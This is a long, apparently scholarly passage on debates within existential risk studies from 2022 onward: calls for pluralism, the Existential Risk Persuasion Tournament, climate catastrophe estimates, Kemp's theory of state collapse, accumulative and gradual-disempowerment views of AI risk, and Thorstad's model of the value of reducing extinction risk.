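| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In the first study, concern about both went up. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third study did not replicate it. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

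This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that reading about extinction makes the public care less about bias or misinformation. But the experiments measured opinions after a single set of headlines, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. They also did not cover the people whose attention is most limited, such as regulators. A regulator that assigns ten of its 20 staff to extinction risks has ten left for everything else, even if all 20 still worry about bias. To find out whether that happens, researchers would have to track budgets, staff time and parliamentary hearings before and after governments took up the subject in 2023.

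## 2022 to 2024: the call for pluralism and the objections to it

Cremer and Kemp had recommended a more diverse field, and Cremer had proposed reforms to its funding. From 2022, other existential risk researchers made diversity their main subject and called for pluralism, meaning that the field should draw on several definitions, methods, ethical views and sources of funding.

In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and SJ Beard wrote that the field was at a crossroads because many risks were becoming more urgent just as its scholars had more chance to influence the response. They asked how researchers choose which risks to work on, why extreme technological risks should come before other global problems, and what harm the field might do. They also asked which research approaches are possible, whether the field can be coherent as a science,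 how it should seek influence, how diverse it is, and how its members should keep discussing these matters as it grows.

Sundaram, Maas and Beard explored why people might answer the seven questions differently, without giving definitive answers themselves. They asked less of the field than Cremer and Kemp had. A researcher could take all seven questions seriously and still keep what Cremer and Kemp call the techno-utopian approach, as long as they could explain why.

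### Simple and complex risk

Gideon Futerman, who was studying how reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might affect existential risk, asked for something more specific in a talk to effective altruists in Rotterdam in late 2022, where he contrasted two paradigms. Researchers using the "simple" one identify the most important hazards, estimate how likely each is to cause a catastrophe, and look for neglected and tractable ways to prevent it. Those using the "complex" one assume that economies, governments and ecosystems are so closely connected that a catastrophe may come from a chain of failures that nobody could have predicted.

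Futerman thought effective altruists had neglected the complex paradigm. He pointed out that the conference's app let people list AI, nuclear security, climate change or biosecurity as an interest, but not vulnerability or systemic risk. In one of his examples, a deadly pandemic spreads through international trade, governments respond by cutting transport, and the cuts combine with climate change to cause famines across the world. This scenario has no obvious place in a table of separate hazards like the one in Ord's *The Precipice*.

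The two paradigms also use different tools. Followers of the simple approach forecast how likely an outcome is. Futerman preferred foresight, in which people work out a range of possible futures without giving them probabilities. In his own research, he planned to have experts write stories about how governments that were reflecting sunlight would cope with various disasters. A weakness that turned up in many of the stories would probably be worth fixing, even though none of them would come true in detail.

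Futerman also gave an example in which two dangers partly cancel out. If a nuclear war interrupted a programme to reflect sunlight, the sudden warming would coincide with cooling from soot, and he thought the programme would probably soften the war's effects on the climate slightly. Studying how risks interact therefore won't always raise estimates of the risk.

Ord agreed in his reply that the field should have both approaches. He preferred to start with a simple model and add complexity only to fix a glaring fault, because other people can check a simple model's conclusions without spending months on it. He was happy to wait for important results from those who preferred complex models. Another reader offered him such a result from Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson's work on how islands would cope with global disasters. New Zealand grows plenty of food, but it moves the food by road and has closed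 its only oil refinery. If trade stopped, the country could have no fuel to deliver the food.

This is a good answer to Ord because anyone can check it and a government could act on it. It also makes the two paradigms look closer together than Futerman describes them. Boyd and Wilson found the weakness by asking what one country would need if its imports stopped, without claiming that the world is too complicated to predict.

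### Eighteen signatories

The Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a workshop on pluralism from 11 to 14 May 2023. Eighteen attendees signed a statement and released it on 15 August. Futerman, its principal author, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day as *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, 2023).

The signatories came from a wide range of institutions. Beard and Paul Ingram worked at the Cambridge centre, Anders Sandberg at the Future of Humanity Institute, and David Thorstad at the Global Priorities Institute. Paul Edwards directed the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, and Thomas Meier directed a centre in Heidelberg for apocalyptic and post-apocalyptic studies. Erica Thompson studied the limits of mathematical models at University College London. Florian Ulrich Jehn, later the corresponding author of a review of the field's literature, worked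 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Mónica Ulloa Ruiz worked on policy at Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-language organisation.

Bostrom, Ord and Kemp did not sign the statement. Only people at the workshop could sign, so little can be inferred about their views from this. The signatories broadly supported the statement but did not necessarily agree with every point. Some defined existential risk by lost potential and others by lost expected value. A few thought it inseparable from threats to particular communities and their "worlds", which is close to Schuster and Woods's objection to Bostrom.

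They gave four reasons for pluralism:

- **Uncertainty.** The evidence about many existential risks is so sparse that several starting assumptions may be equally reasonable, so the field should hedge its bets.
- **Disagreement.** People who argue with each other may have ideas that none of them would have had alone.
- **Coalitions.** Much of the work of reducing risk is political, and groups with different motives can support the same policy.
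- **Ethics.** Nobody can be certain which moral theory is right, and how we should respond to existential risk depends partly on that.

The third reason is that people who disagree about future generations can still lobby for the same law. A longtermist might want food stores because a famine could lead to permanent collapse, while an aid worker wants them because people would starve.

The signatories wanted more work from neglected disciplines such as archaeology, anthropology and peace studies, and more researchers from outside the United States and northern Europe. They also thought that the power to support different approaches should be spread across the community rather than held by a few funders. They admitted that all this would take time and money, require influential people to give up some power, and create more conflict. The field would also take longer to agree on anything, including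 its priorities.

### What the forecasters could not settle

A forecasting contest from the previous year partly tests the argument from uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change and existential risk in general, along with 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

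Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers awarded prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

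| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI (experts on AI only) | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups made these forecasts after months of argument, but their views had hardly converged. The experts still thought extinction six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction caused by AI about eight times as likely. Few people changed their minds much, although they could earn money by persuading each other.

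The institute checked the short-range forecasts in 2025. On four questions about progress in AI, including whether a machine would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Both groups had underestimated the progress, the superforecasters more so. But across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the forecasters who feared extinction most did no better or worse than those who feared it least.

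The tournament supports the signatories' first reason. If the evidence were strong, well-informed participants with a reason to listen to each other should have moved closer together, but they did not. No one can yet use the participants' records to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe, either.

The tournament is less encouraging for the signatories' second reason, that disagreement is productive. The participants disagreed substantially, argued for months and mostly kept their original views. The signatories could reply that they wanted disagreement to produce new ideas, whether or not it led to agreement, but the tournament did not measure new ideas. It also covered only part of the variety they had in mind, because everyone in it had to express their views as probabilities. Someone who shares Futerman's doubts about forecasting might say that it was the wrong method for both groups.

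Wide disagreement also doesn't show that all approaches are equally good, because one of the two groups may be closer to the truth about extinction. The case for funding both depends on what the field gains by dividing its effort while it doesn't know which group is closer.

### When to divide the work

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better by dividing its effort among approaches, even when every member agrees on which one is most promising. This is because the tenth team to try an approach usually adds less than the first.

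Suppose only one of two approaches to a problem can work. A team using that approach has a one in two chance of solving the problem, independently of the other teams. The table compares putting every team on the approach that seems more likely to work with dividing the teams between the two.

| Confidence in the favourite | Number of teams | All on the favourite | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 60% chance of success | 97% (five on each) |
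| 90% | 10 | 90% | 98% (seven and three) |
| 60% | 2 | 45% | 50% (one on each) |
| 90% | 2 | 67.5% | 50% (one on each) |

A funder with ten teams who is 90 per cent confident in one of two approaches should still assign three teams to the other. A funder with only two teams should split them only if that confidence is below two-thirds.

The last row shows when urgency favours focus. A short deadline has the same effect as a shortage of teams, because less work gets done before it. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, and is fairly sure which research would help, can therefore accept everything the signatories wrote about uncertainty in general and still want to concentrate on that research. The signatories had conceded that a pluralist field would be slower to agree on priorities. For a donor with a billion dollars and several years, the second row is the better guide. The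 example also leaves out that some projects need a minimum size, so three teams with a third of a laboratory each may achieve nothing.

Kitcher also thought ambition could help divide the work. A scientist who wants credit for a discovery has a better chance of being first in a less crowded area. That incentive is much weaker if one donor provides most of the money and prefers the crowded area, so his analysis gives some support to the signatories' demand about funding.

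Kevin Zollman, another philosopher of science, studied a different way for a community to lose variety. If everyone quickly hears about the same discouraging result, they may all abandon a good idea at once. His example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a researcher examined more than a thousand stomach samples and found no bacteria, because his method missed them, and most scientists dropped the idea for almost 30 years. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later showed that the bacteria were there, and won a Nobel Prize.

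But doctors could eventually tell that Marshall and Warren were right, because antibiotics cured their patients. In Kitcher's analysis, too, everyone can recognise a solution when a team finds it. Researchers in existential risk studies often have no way to tell which answer is right. If one group puts the chance of extinction at 6 per cent and another at 1 per cent, a third group with new methods may only add a third estimate. Pluralism is more useful for questions that researchers can test, such as whether a crop will grow with less sunlight or whether a country could deliver food without imported fuel.

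### "Be specific"

The statement got a cool reception on the Effective Altruism Forum. On one copy of the discussion, it has 29 points and the first critical comment has 59. The commenter, a user called quinn, complained of "applause-lighting", the forum's term for saying things that win approval without committing anyone to anything. Quinn wanted a list of the ideas that deserved more attention and another of those that should stay marginal.

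Futerman conceded that the vagueness was a weakness, but said it had been necessary to get such different people to sign. In later replies he said he would like to see research on how failures spread and where best to interrupt them, and on the organisations that create the most risk and how to reduce their power to do so. He stressed that this was his own list and only a small part of what a pluralist field might do.

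He was also willing to bet that if the same community had been discussing both AI and the deliberate cooling of the planet, it would have considered a pause in AI development much earlier. This is plausible, since people who study planetary cooling have long argued over whether to ban it. Cremer and Kemp had similarly complained in 2021 that the field's scholars rarely asked how to stop a dangerous technology. Still, the comparison with planetary cooling doesn't show that contact with another field would have been enough, because researchers may have known about moratoriums and thought one on AI would fail.

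Other critics suspected "diversity" meant one political outlook. A user called Larks wrote that effective altruism and the existential risk movement were overwhelmingly left-wing, and asked how to attract more conservatives. Futerman thought the left-right spectrum was too crude to describe the field's politics. But he suggested developing a philosophy of existential risk from the ideas of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative, and said conservatives ought to have a lot to say about preventing catastrophe.

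John Halstead, who wrote a long report on climate change and existential risk, objected more harshly in the discussion under the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. He wrote that every appeal to diversity he had seen on the forum was really an appeal to fold effective altruism into other left-wing movements. If differences were a strength, he asked, why not recruit homophobes, or people who want China to invade Taiwan? He expected Futerman to exclude those differences. But then, Halstead argued, the claim was only that some kinds of diversity are good, which everyone already believes, and the signatories should explain how to tell which.

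Futerman replied that the statement was about existential risk studies, of which effective altruism was only one part, and that he did not want racists or homophobes in the field. He agreed that the boundaries were hard to draw, but thought a more varied community could work them out over time better than its founders could in advance. He rejected Halstead's suggestion that he and Kemp wanted to turn effective altruism into something like the climate protest movement Extinction Rebellion. Halstead did not withdraw the suggestion. Later, Futerman apologized for getting defensive, and Halstead took most of the blame for the tension.

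Halstead was right that the statement gives no criterion. One could be developed from the statement's own reasons, which favour some kinds of variety more than others. The argument from uncertainty supports adding a view if it would lead to different research and the evidence isn't strongly against it. That would admit a conservative who thinks old institutions protect us better than new ones, as well as an anthropologist who studies how villages survive famines, but it gives no reason to recruit someone for their prejudices. The argument for coalitions is less selective, because a group can be politically useful even if its beliefs are false.

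Halstead also associated his picture of left-wing activism with the Cambridge centre. A commenter who seemed to know the centre's internal discussions said that it fitted only part of the centre. Staff regularly rejected that outlook as a majority position when the whole group met, and many were indifferent to it or disagreed with it. The commenter thought that the more activist groups had become the centre's public face and were crowding out other, "quieter" unorthodox views. The same could happen in a pluralist field, where people who are good at promoting themselves would have an advantage. Futerman, who described himself as "quite loud", agreed that this was a real tension and hoped that spreading control of the money would help.

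### Hiring, grants and the edge of the field

Oscar Delaney, another forum user, distinguished two things the call for diversity might mean. One is a wish for a world in which nationality doesn't affect who gets to take part in research. The other is a policy of hiring or funding people because they come from under-represented groups, even though they do worse on tests and proposals. He agreed with the first and was inclined to reject the second. He also pointed out that selecting for more qualities at once means getting less of each.

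Futerman answered that the usual tests might not select for what the field needs. If funders score applicants on how well they continue existing lines of research, an unusual proposal will score poorly even if it is the one most worth trying. He suggested a lottery in which every proposal above a certain standard has the same chance of a grant. If 30 proposals met the standard and there was money for ten, each would have a one in three chance, whichever ones the funders preferred. The funders' preferences would still affect the standard, so a lottery helps unusual ideas only if the people who set the standard can recognise good work of an unfamiliar kind.

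He also thought some diversity would be cheap. He gave the example of the DEGREES Initiative, which supports scientists in developing countries who study the reflection of sunlight. He believed it had built the world's largest research team on the subject for less than the budget of a fellowship programme in Cambridge. Delaney accepted the point about cost and said he favoured varied ideas much more than demographic criteria. He thought applicants from rich countries would often be better prepared, because they had had more chances to learn.

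When David Althaus asked whether the statement covered s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, Futerman said that at least some of its definitions did. But he wasn't sure that people working on s-risks would gain much from being fully part of existential risk studies. He had the same doubt about purely technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, and expected many signatories to disagree with him. Donors were already spending far more on AI safety than on most of the field's other subjects. If technical AI researchers formed a separate field, existential risk studies would look more varied even though donors still divided their money the same way.

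### Two other statements

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) published its own statement on pluralism, signed by Seth Baum, Tony Barrett and McKenna Fitzgerald. They valued variety in political ideology, age, gender, discipline and profession, but concentrated on ethics. As an example of a limit to pluralism, they rejected ethical views that favour increasing the risk of a global catastrophe, though they thought researchers could still learn from considering them.

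Their main example of a neglected view was ecocentrism, which values the flourishing of ecosystems for its own sake. They knew of only one earlier study of global catastrophic risk that embraced it. In *Greening the Universe*, their colleague Andrea Owe (2022) argued that humanity should avoid catastrophe and then spread ecosystems through space. Like many longtermists, she cared equally about all times and places and wanted to do as much good as possible, but they would fill the galaxy with happy people or minds rather than ecosystems.

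Owe's argument shows that a field can add an ethical view without changing its immediate priorities. An ecocentrist and a total utilitarian could both fund asteroid defence today. They would disagree later, for instance over whether to turn a planet into a nature reserve or a computer. The institute's staff had handled such disagreements in some joint papers by taking no side and writing about what they agreed on. This is easier when the shared policy requires little sacrifice, because people asked to give up a great deal to prevent a catastrophe would want to know what it was for.

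In March 2024, CSER (2024) published a set of principles with 27 named supporters. The supporters included the centre's three founders, Price, Rees and Tallinn, as well as Kemp and Ord, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute over "Democratising Risk". Beard, Ingram and Edwards, who had signed the 2023 statement, also supported the principles. Matthew Connelly, a historian who had written about the population control movement, was listed first.

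That history is prominent in the text. Eminent academics had predicted that hundreds of millions were doomed to starve, and others had warned that humanity was degenerating. The resulting campaigns did great harm to people whom the campaigners judged unfit to make their own decisions about having children. Futerman had told Halstead that some people criticised the 2023 statement for not condemning eugenics, and that he saw the return of such ideas as a danger of pluralism. To address this danger, the 2024 principles ask scholars to be open about their evidence and reasoning, especially when they speak with the authority of science.

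The principles also bear on an objection that Halstead had made to Futerman. Halstead thought it impossible to defend both radical democracy and deference to experts, because if most voters were climate sceptics, a radical democrat would have to accept the repeal of every climate policy, whatever the scientific evidence. The 2024 signatories supported using scientific methods and peer review to identify and measure threats, and giving everyone a say in how society responds. Under this approach, a vote can't change an estimate of how much the planet will warm. Halstead's problem remains, though, because voters could accept or ignore the estimate and still repeal the policies.

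The signatories added that concern about distant threats must not mean neglecting present injustice, and that for many people recent crises had "already ended their world". But they did not repeat the 2023 demand to take funding decisions away from a few donors, so a foundation could accept all the 2024 principles without changing how it chooses its grants.

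## 2022 to 2026: the critics' research on climate, collapse, AI and the value of the future

The 2023 statement and the 2024 principles were about how scholars should study existential risk. Some of the field's critics also did their own research. Kemp studied climate change and the collapse of past states. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on AI, and Thorstad asked how valuable it is to reduce existential risk.

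### Could climate change end civilisation?

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues asked whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or even human extinction, a question they called "dangerously underexplored". The eleven authors included Johan Rockström and Will Steffen, who had helped develop the planetary boundaries framework. *Climate Endgame* reviewed what scientists knew, defined terms and proposed a research agenda, but gave no probability for either outcome.

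They avoided the usual definition of existential risk because they found it too ambiguous for scientific work. They defined global catastrophic risk as the chance of losing a quarter of the world's population, with severe disruption of systems such as food. They used "decimation" for the loss of a tenth, and "extinction threat" for anything that plausibly adds significantly to the total risk of extinction. Climate change could therefore be an extinction threat even if it never killed everyone by itself.

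The agenda has four parts. Researchers would study the most extreme long-term states of the climate, the ways warming could cause mass deaths, and the weaknesses that could turn a local crisis into a global one. They would then combine the results with other dangers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment". One suggested method is to run existing complex models, such as those built to understand the 2008 financial crisis, on standard disaster scenarios to see where shortages or food export bans would appear.

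Kemp and colleagues' best-known figures concern heat. About 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, which cover 0.8 per cent of the Earth's land, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Kemp and colleagues combined nine climate models with a population forecast and found that around two billion people could live in such places by about 2070. They compared a map of these places with an index of fragile states and found a large overlap. They also cite research on the four largest maize-growing regions, where the annual chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7 per cent at 2 °C of warming to 86 per cent at 4 °C.

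The two billion figure is an estimate of how many people would live with extreme heat, not how many would die. Some could move, or afford cooling and imported food. The figure also depends on a scenario with fairly high emissions and high population growth. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) called that scenario implausible because it assumes a world that still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. They agreed that researchers should study catastrophes, but thought the literature already overemphasised extreme scenarios. They also warned that fear of overpopulation had once led governments to sterilise people by force.

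Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that a high-emissions scenario is different from a catastrophe. Disaster could begin with emissions, the climate's response to them, the resulting damage, the fragility of societies or people's reactions. They calculated that if each of these five has a 99 per cent chance of going well, independently of the others, there is a 5 per cent chance that at least one goes catastrophically wrong.

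That sum assumes one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If two of the five had to fail together, the chance would be about one in 1,000. Kemp and colleagues say the five are not really independent, and failures that tend to occur together would raise the second figure. But the 99 per cent is also an assumption, so the calculation shows how risks can add up, not how large they are.

John Halstead did try to estimate the risk in *Climate change and longtermism*, a report he wrote as research for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. It came out at about the same time as "Climate Endgame". He thought 2.7 °C of warming was the most likely result of current policies, with about a 5 per cent chance of 4 °C and well under a 1 per cent chance of 6 °C. If people somehow burned all the fossil fuel they could recover, the most likely result would be 7 °C.

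Halstead found it hard to get the risk of extinction from the direct effects of climate change above one in 100,000. The most plausible route would be a runaway greenhouse effect, which according to the models he cites needs at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The level was then 415, and he thought burning all the recoverable fossil fuel could not raise it that far. The Earth has also been as much as 17 °C hotter without all life dying. For indirect effects, he thought the most likely path ran from damaged harvests to civil conflict and then to war between major powers. His best guess for the risk of an existential catastrophe by such indirect routes was one in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above one in 1,000.

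He warned that these models could give a false sense of precision, since almost nobody had studied some of their inputs. A later *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* says 19 experts vetted the report, though it did not go through a journal's peer review. His figures also aren't fully independent of Ord's. Torres pointed out in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (2022), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that Ord had based his one-in-1,000 estimate partly on Halstead's unpublished work.

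Critics asked Halstead on the Effective Altruism Forum why he had not discussed cascading risks, in which one failure sets off others. He replied that he had covered them implicitly and that they would not change his conclusions. He did not believe society was so tightly connected that mild changes in climate could bring it down.

The two sides' temperatures are closer than their argument over scenarios suggests. The scenario behind the heat map reaches 2.8 °C by about 2070, while Halstead expects 2.7 °C on current policies. They disagree more about what such warming would do to societies, particularly after some other disaster. Kemp and colleagues call the risk "latent", meaning that a hot climate might be manageable in good times but prevent recovery after a nuclear war. Halstead accepts that survivors would have to rebuild in a less hospitable climate.

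Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a war or pandemic destroys industrial civilisation this century, and that the chance of never recovering is 10 per cent without warming and 15 per cent with it. Climate change then adds 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000, to existential risk. For it to add only one in 100,000, warming could raise the chance of never recovering by only a twentieth of a percentage point. Nobody has good enough evidence to choose between those numbers. Halstead makes a strong case that heat alone won't kill everyone, but his low estimate for indirect effects is much less secure. That supports the call for more research, which Peñuelas and Nogué also endorsed in *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* (2023).

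### What brought down past states

Kemp's book on collapse, *Goliath's Curse* (2025), supplies some of the history that "Climate Endgame" called for. Kemp uses "Goliath" for what others call civilisation, a society in which a few people dominate the rest. In an interview with the German newspaper taz, *Historiker Luke Kemp über Zivilisationen*, he says that wealth and inequality grow within a Goliath until they set off its collapse.

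Kemp thinks Goliaths needed three kinds of "fuel": lootable resources, weapons that a few people can monopolise, and land that is hard to leave. Grain is lootable because it ripens at a known time and people store it, so an armed group can seize some every year. Hunter-gatherers could walk away from a bully, but farmers who left their fields would lose their food.

Kemp adds a psychological cause. Everyone wants status, but people who get it by force and intimidation are often good at climbing hierarchies. He told taz that about 1 per cent of people meet the clinical criteria for psychopathy, compared with perhaps 3 to 21 per cent in parliaments and boardrooms. As rulers like these take more for themselves, corruption spreads and ordinary people have less reason to defend the state. A drought or invasion that the state might once have survived can then destroy it.

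The evidence comes partly from databases of past societies. Open Forum's *Goliath's curse* names two, MOROS (Mortality of States) and the Seshat Global History Databank. Kim's (2026) review in the Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*, *몰락한 문명이 현대 인류에 보내는 경고장*, reports that Kemp analysed more than 300 states from the last 5,000 years and found that they lasted 326 years on average, but that empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155. The publisher's description gives a count of more than 440 "societal lifespans", which may include societies that were not states.

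An average lifespan can't show that states carry the seed of their own destruction. If every state had a one in 326 chance of ending each year, whatever its age, the average would also be 326 years, and bad luck would explain every collapse. Kemp's theory requires the yearly risk to rise as a state ages. The *Goliath's Curse* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, copied from an encyclopedia article, traces the book to "The vulnerability of aging states", a paper Kemp wrote with Marten Scheffer and others. They tested for rising risk with survival analysis, which doctors use to measure how patients' risk of dying changes over time.

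Even if states are more likely to collapse as they age, that would not show that inequality is the cause. Older states may also have exhausted their soil, gained more enemies or built up debts. To test Kemp's explanation, researchers would have to compare states of similar age and size and see whether the more unequal ones fell sooner. Archaeologists can roughly measure inequality from house sizes and grave goods, but only where they have excavated enough houses and graves.

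The dates are uncertain too. The Roman Empire ended in 476 if only the western half counts, and in 1453 if Constantinople does too. The short lives of large empires may partly reflect such choices, because when an empire loses half its provinces, researchers can record either a collapse or a smaller state that carries on.

Kemp also argues that collapse often benefited ordinary people by freeing them from taxes and forced labour, and that the surviving laments come mainly from elites who had lost their privileges. Insights' *5000 Years of Civilisation Laid Bare*, a review in an Australian church magazine, mentions Cahokia, a North American city of earth mounds that its people left. Kemp also uses evidence from bones to support his low view of early states. Publishers Weekly's *Goliath’s Curse* describes his evidence that long hours of grinding grain deformed early farming women's knees and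 toes.

Such evidence shows that early farming and rule by elites were hard on many people. It is weaker evidence that collapse helped them, because the healthier skeletons from after a collapse belong to people who survived it. If a third of a population starved and the rest then ate better, average health would improve, but it would be odd to say that the collapse had been good for the population.

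Walter Scheidel, a historian of inequality, called the book the one on collapse he had always hoped someone would write, and the archaeologist Eric Cline also recommended it. But their remarks appear as endorsements in Penguin's *Luke Kemp*, and publishers don't print unfavourable ones. Peter Turchin, who also recommended the book, helped found the Seshat databank, so he is not an independent judge of that evidence. Newspaper reviewers were more reserved about the book's scope. Andrew Lynch of the *Irish Times* placed it in the "great unifying theory" genre, and Ed Simon of the *New York Times* compared it to the economist Thomas Piketty "filtered through Mad Max". Even with the praise, specialists still need to check the book's theory case by case, because it explains 5,000 years of collapses with one main cause.

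Kemp fears collapse now, even if it was survivable and often welcome in the past, because he thinks, like Liu and colleagues, that it would be global. He argues that a single Goliath with nuclear weapons and closely connected industries now covers the whole world, and that most people no longer know how to grow their own food. This is plausible, but it rests on facts about the present, so the ancient record can't confirm it. His history is better evidence that powerful states fall than that the next collapse could end humanity. He doesn't consider a collapse inevitable, and told taz that activists who do are wrong to be fatalistic. He does like their emphasis on building communities instead of hoarding beans and guns.

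### Many small harms from AI

Most accounts of existential risk from AI involve one dramatic failure, such as Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, which does not require superintelligence. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until an event it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

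Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic trouble, and the infringement of rights. By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on facts. Criminals control huge networks of household devices, and small laboratories can use AI to design pathogens. Governments watch their citizens, who have learned to censor themselves. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. None of this has ended civilisation, but a crisis then unfolds:

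1. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.
2. The blackouts stop essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. People protest and riot. After years of disinformation, they don't believe official instructions, so governments struggle to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communications make more errors because conditions have changed so much.
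5. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
6. So many systems have failed together that none can help repair the others, and the collapse may become irreversible.

The hypothesis depends on the harms multiplying the risk rather than just adding to it. Suppose a healthy society has a 1 per cent chance of failing to cope with such a cyberattack. That chance rises to 6 per cent if each of the five problems adds a percentage point, but to 32 per cent if each one doubles it. Separate studies of privacy, jobs and disinformation would miss most of the danger in the second case, which is why Kasirzadeh wants researchers to study the connections between the problems.

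She considers the objection that people recovered from past collapses. Like Kemp, she replies that the world is now much more closely connected, and she cites COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but trade and production recovered within a few years, so it gives little support to the claim that recovery would be impossible. The last step of her scenario therefore remains the weakest. Survivors of a global collapse would still have books, tools and farmland, so something else would have to stop them from ever rebuilding, such as a ruined climate or a war that kept destroying what they built.

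Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the result is a catastrophe that people might recover from. This version is easier to defend and would justify many of the same policies. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants separate bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for signs of a wider crisis.

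Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues soon extended the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces both, people could lose influence step by step even if no AI system rebelled. This version does not require a blackout or a crash. It also avoids much of the objection about recovery, because people can rebuild a broken power grid more easily than they can take back control of institutions that run well without them. However, the scenario requires governments and voters to keep giving up power after they notice the loss.

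Both arguments describe how a disaster could happen but don't measure how likely it is. Kasirzadeh suggests using computer simulations to study the feedback between systems. Researchers could also study real blackouts and cyberattacks to check whether countries with less trust and more automation take longer to recover from shocks of the same size. If they don't, the harms probably add up without making each other worse.

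### What is a safer century worth?

Kemp and Kasirzadeh disagree with other scholars about which dangers are real. Thorstad questions how much good it does to reduce the risk of extinction, whatever the danger. Riley Harris's *Summary* of his work for the Global Priorities Institute describes the view he challenges, that making extinction slightly less likely would do far more good than tackling problems such as poverty. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) uses a simple model to show that a high risk of extinction doesn't strengthen the case for this view, though its supporters often cite high risk to support it.

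Suppose that humanity has the same chance of going extinct, r, in every century, and that each century it survives is worth v. It has a chance of 1 − r of surviving one century, (1 − r)² of surviving two, and so on. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Each term is the previous one multiplied by 1 − r, so the whole series adds up to the first term divided by r.

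Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gets v for this century and can expect v(1 − r)/r from later ones, which makes v/r in total. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The risk r has cancelled out. The table gives the results for a high risk and a low one.

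| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 4v | 99v |
| Chance of surviving this century | 80% | 99% |
| The same chance after halving this century's risk | 90% | 99.5% |
| Gain from halving this century's risk | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| Gain from cutting this century's risk by one percentage point | 0.05v | 1v |

When the risk is high, there is more to remove but less to save, because humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. In this model the two effects balance exactly, and even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century. If a project cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, as in the last row, a pessimist should value it less than an optimist.

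This greatly lowers the figure in Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 10⁸ expected lives on Earth alone. With a 20 per cent risk in every century and eight billion lives per century, humanity can expect only 4 × 10¹⁰ lives if it survives this one. The same cut would then save about 400 expected lives. That is still worth a lot, but a donor would have to compare its cost with that of saving lives with malaria nets.

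The value of a century might not stay at v, because humanity could grow and spread through space. If the centuries are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, the gain from cutting this century's risk becomes fv/r. Halving the risk is then worth 2.5v if the risk is 20 per cent and 50v if it is 1 per cent. Growth makes prevention more valuable, but the increase is far larger on optimists' estimates of risk than on pessimists', because a species that is likely to die soon has little time to grow.

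A better reply is that the risk will change over time. Many scholars think humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity survives this period, they expect the risk to fall to a very low level and stay there. *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's later version of the argument, treats this hypothesis as the best way for a pessimist to defend the astronomical value of prevention, but calls it a "questionable empirical assumption".

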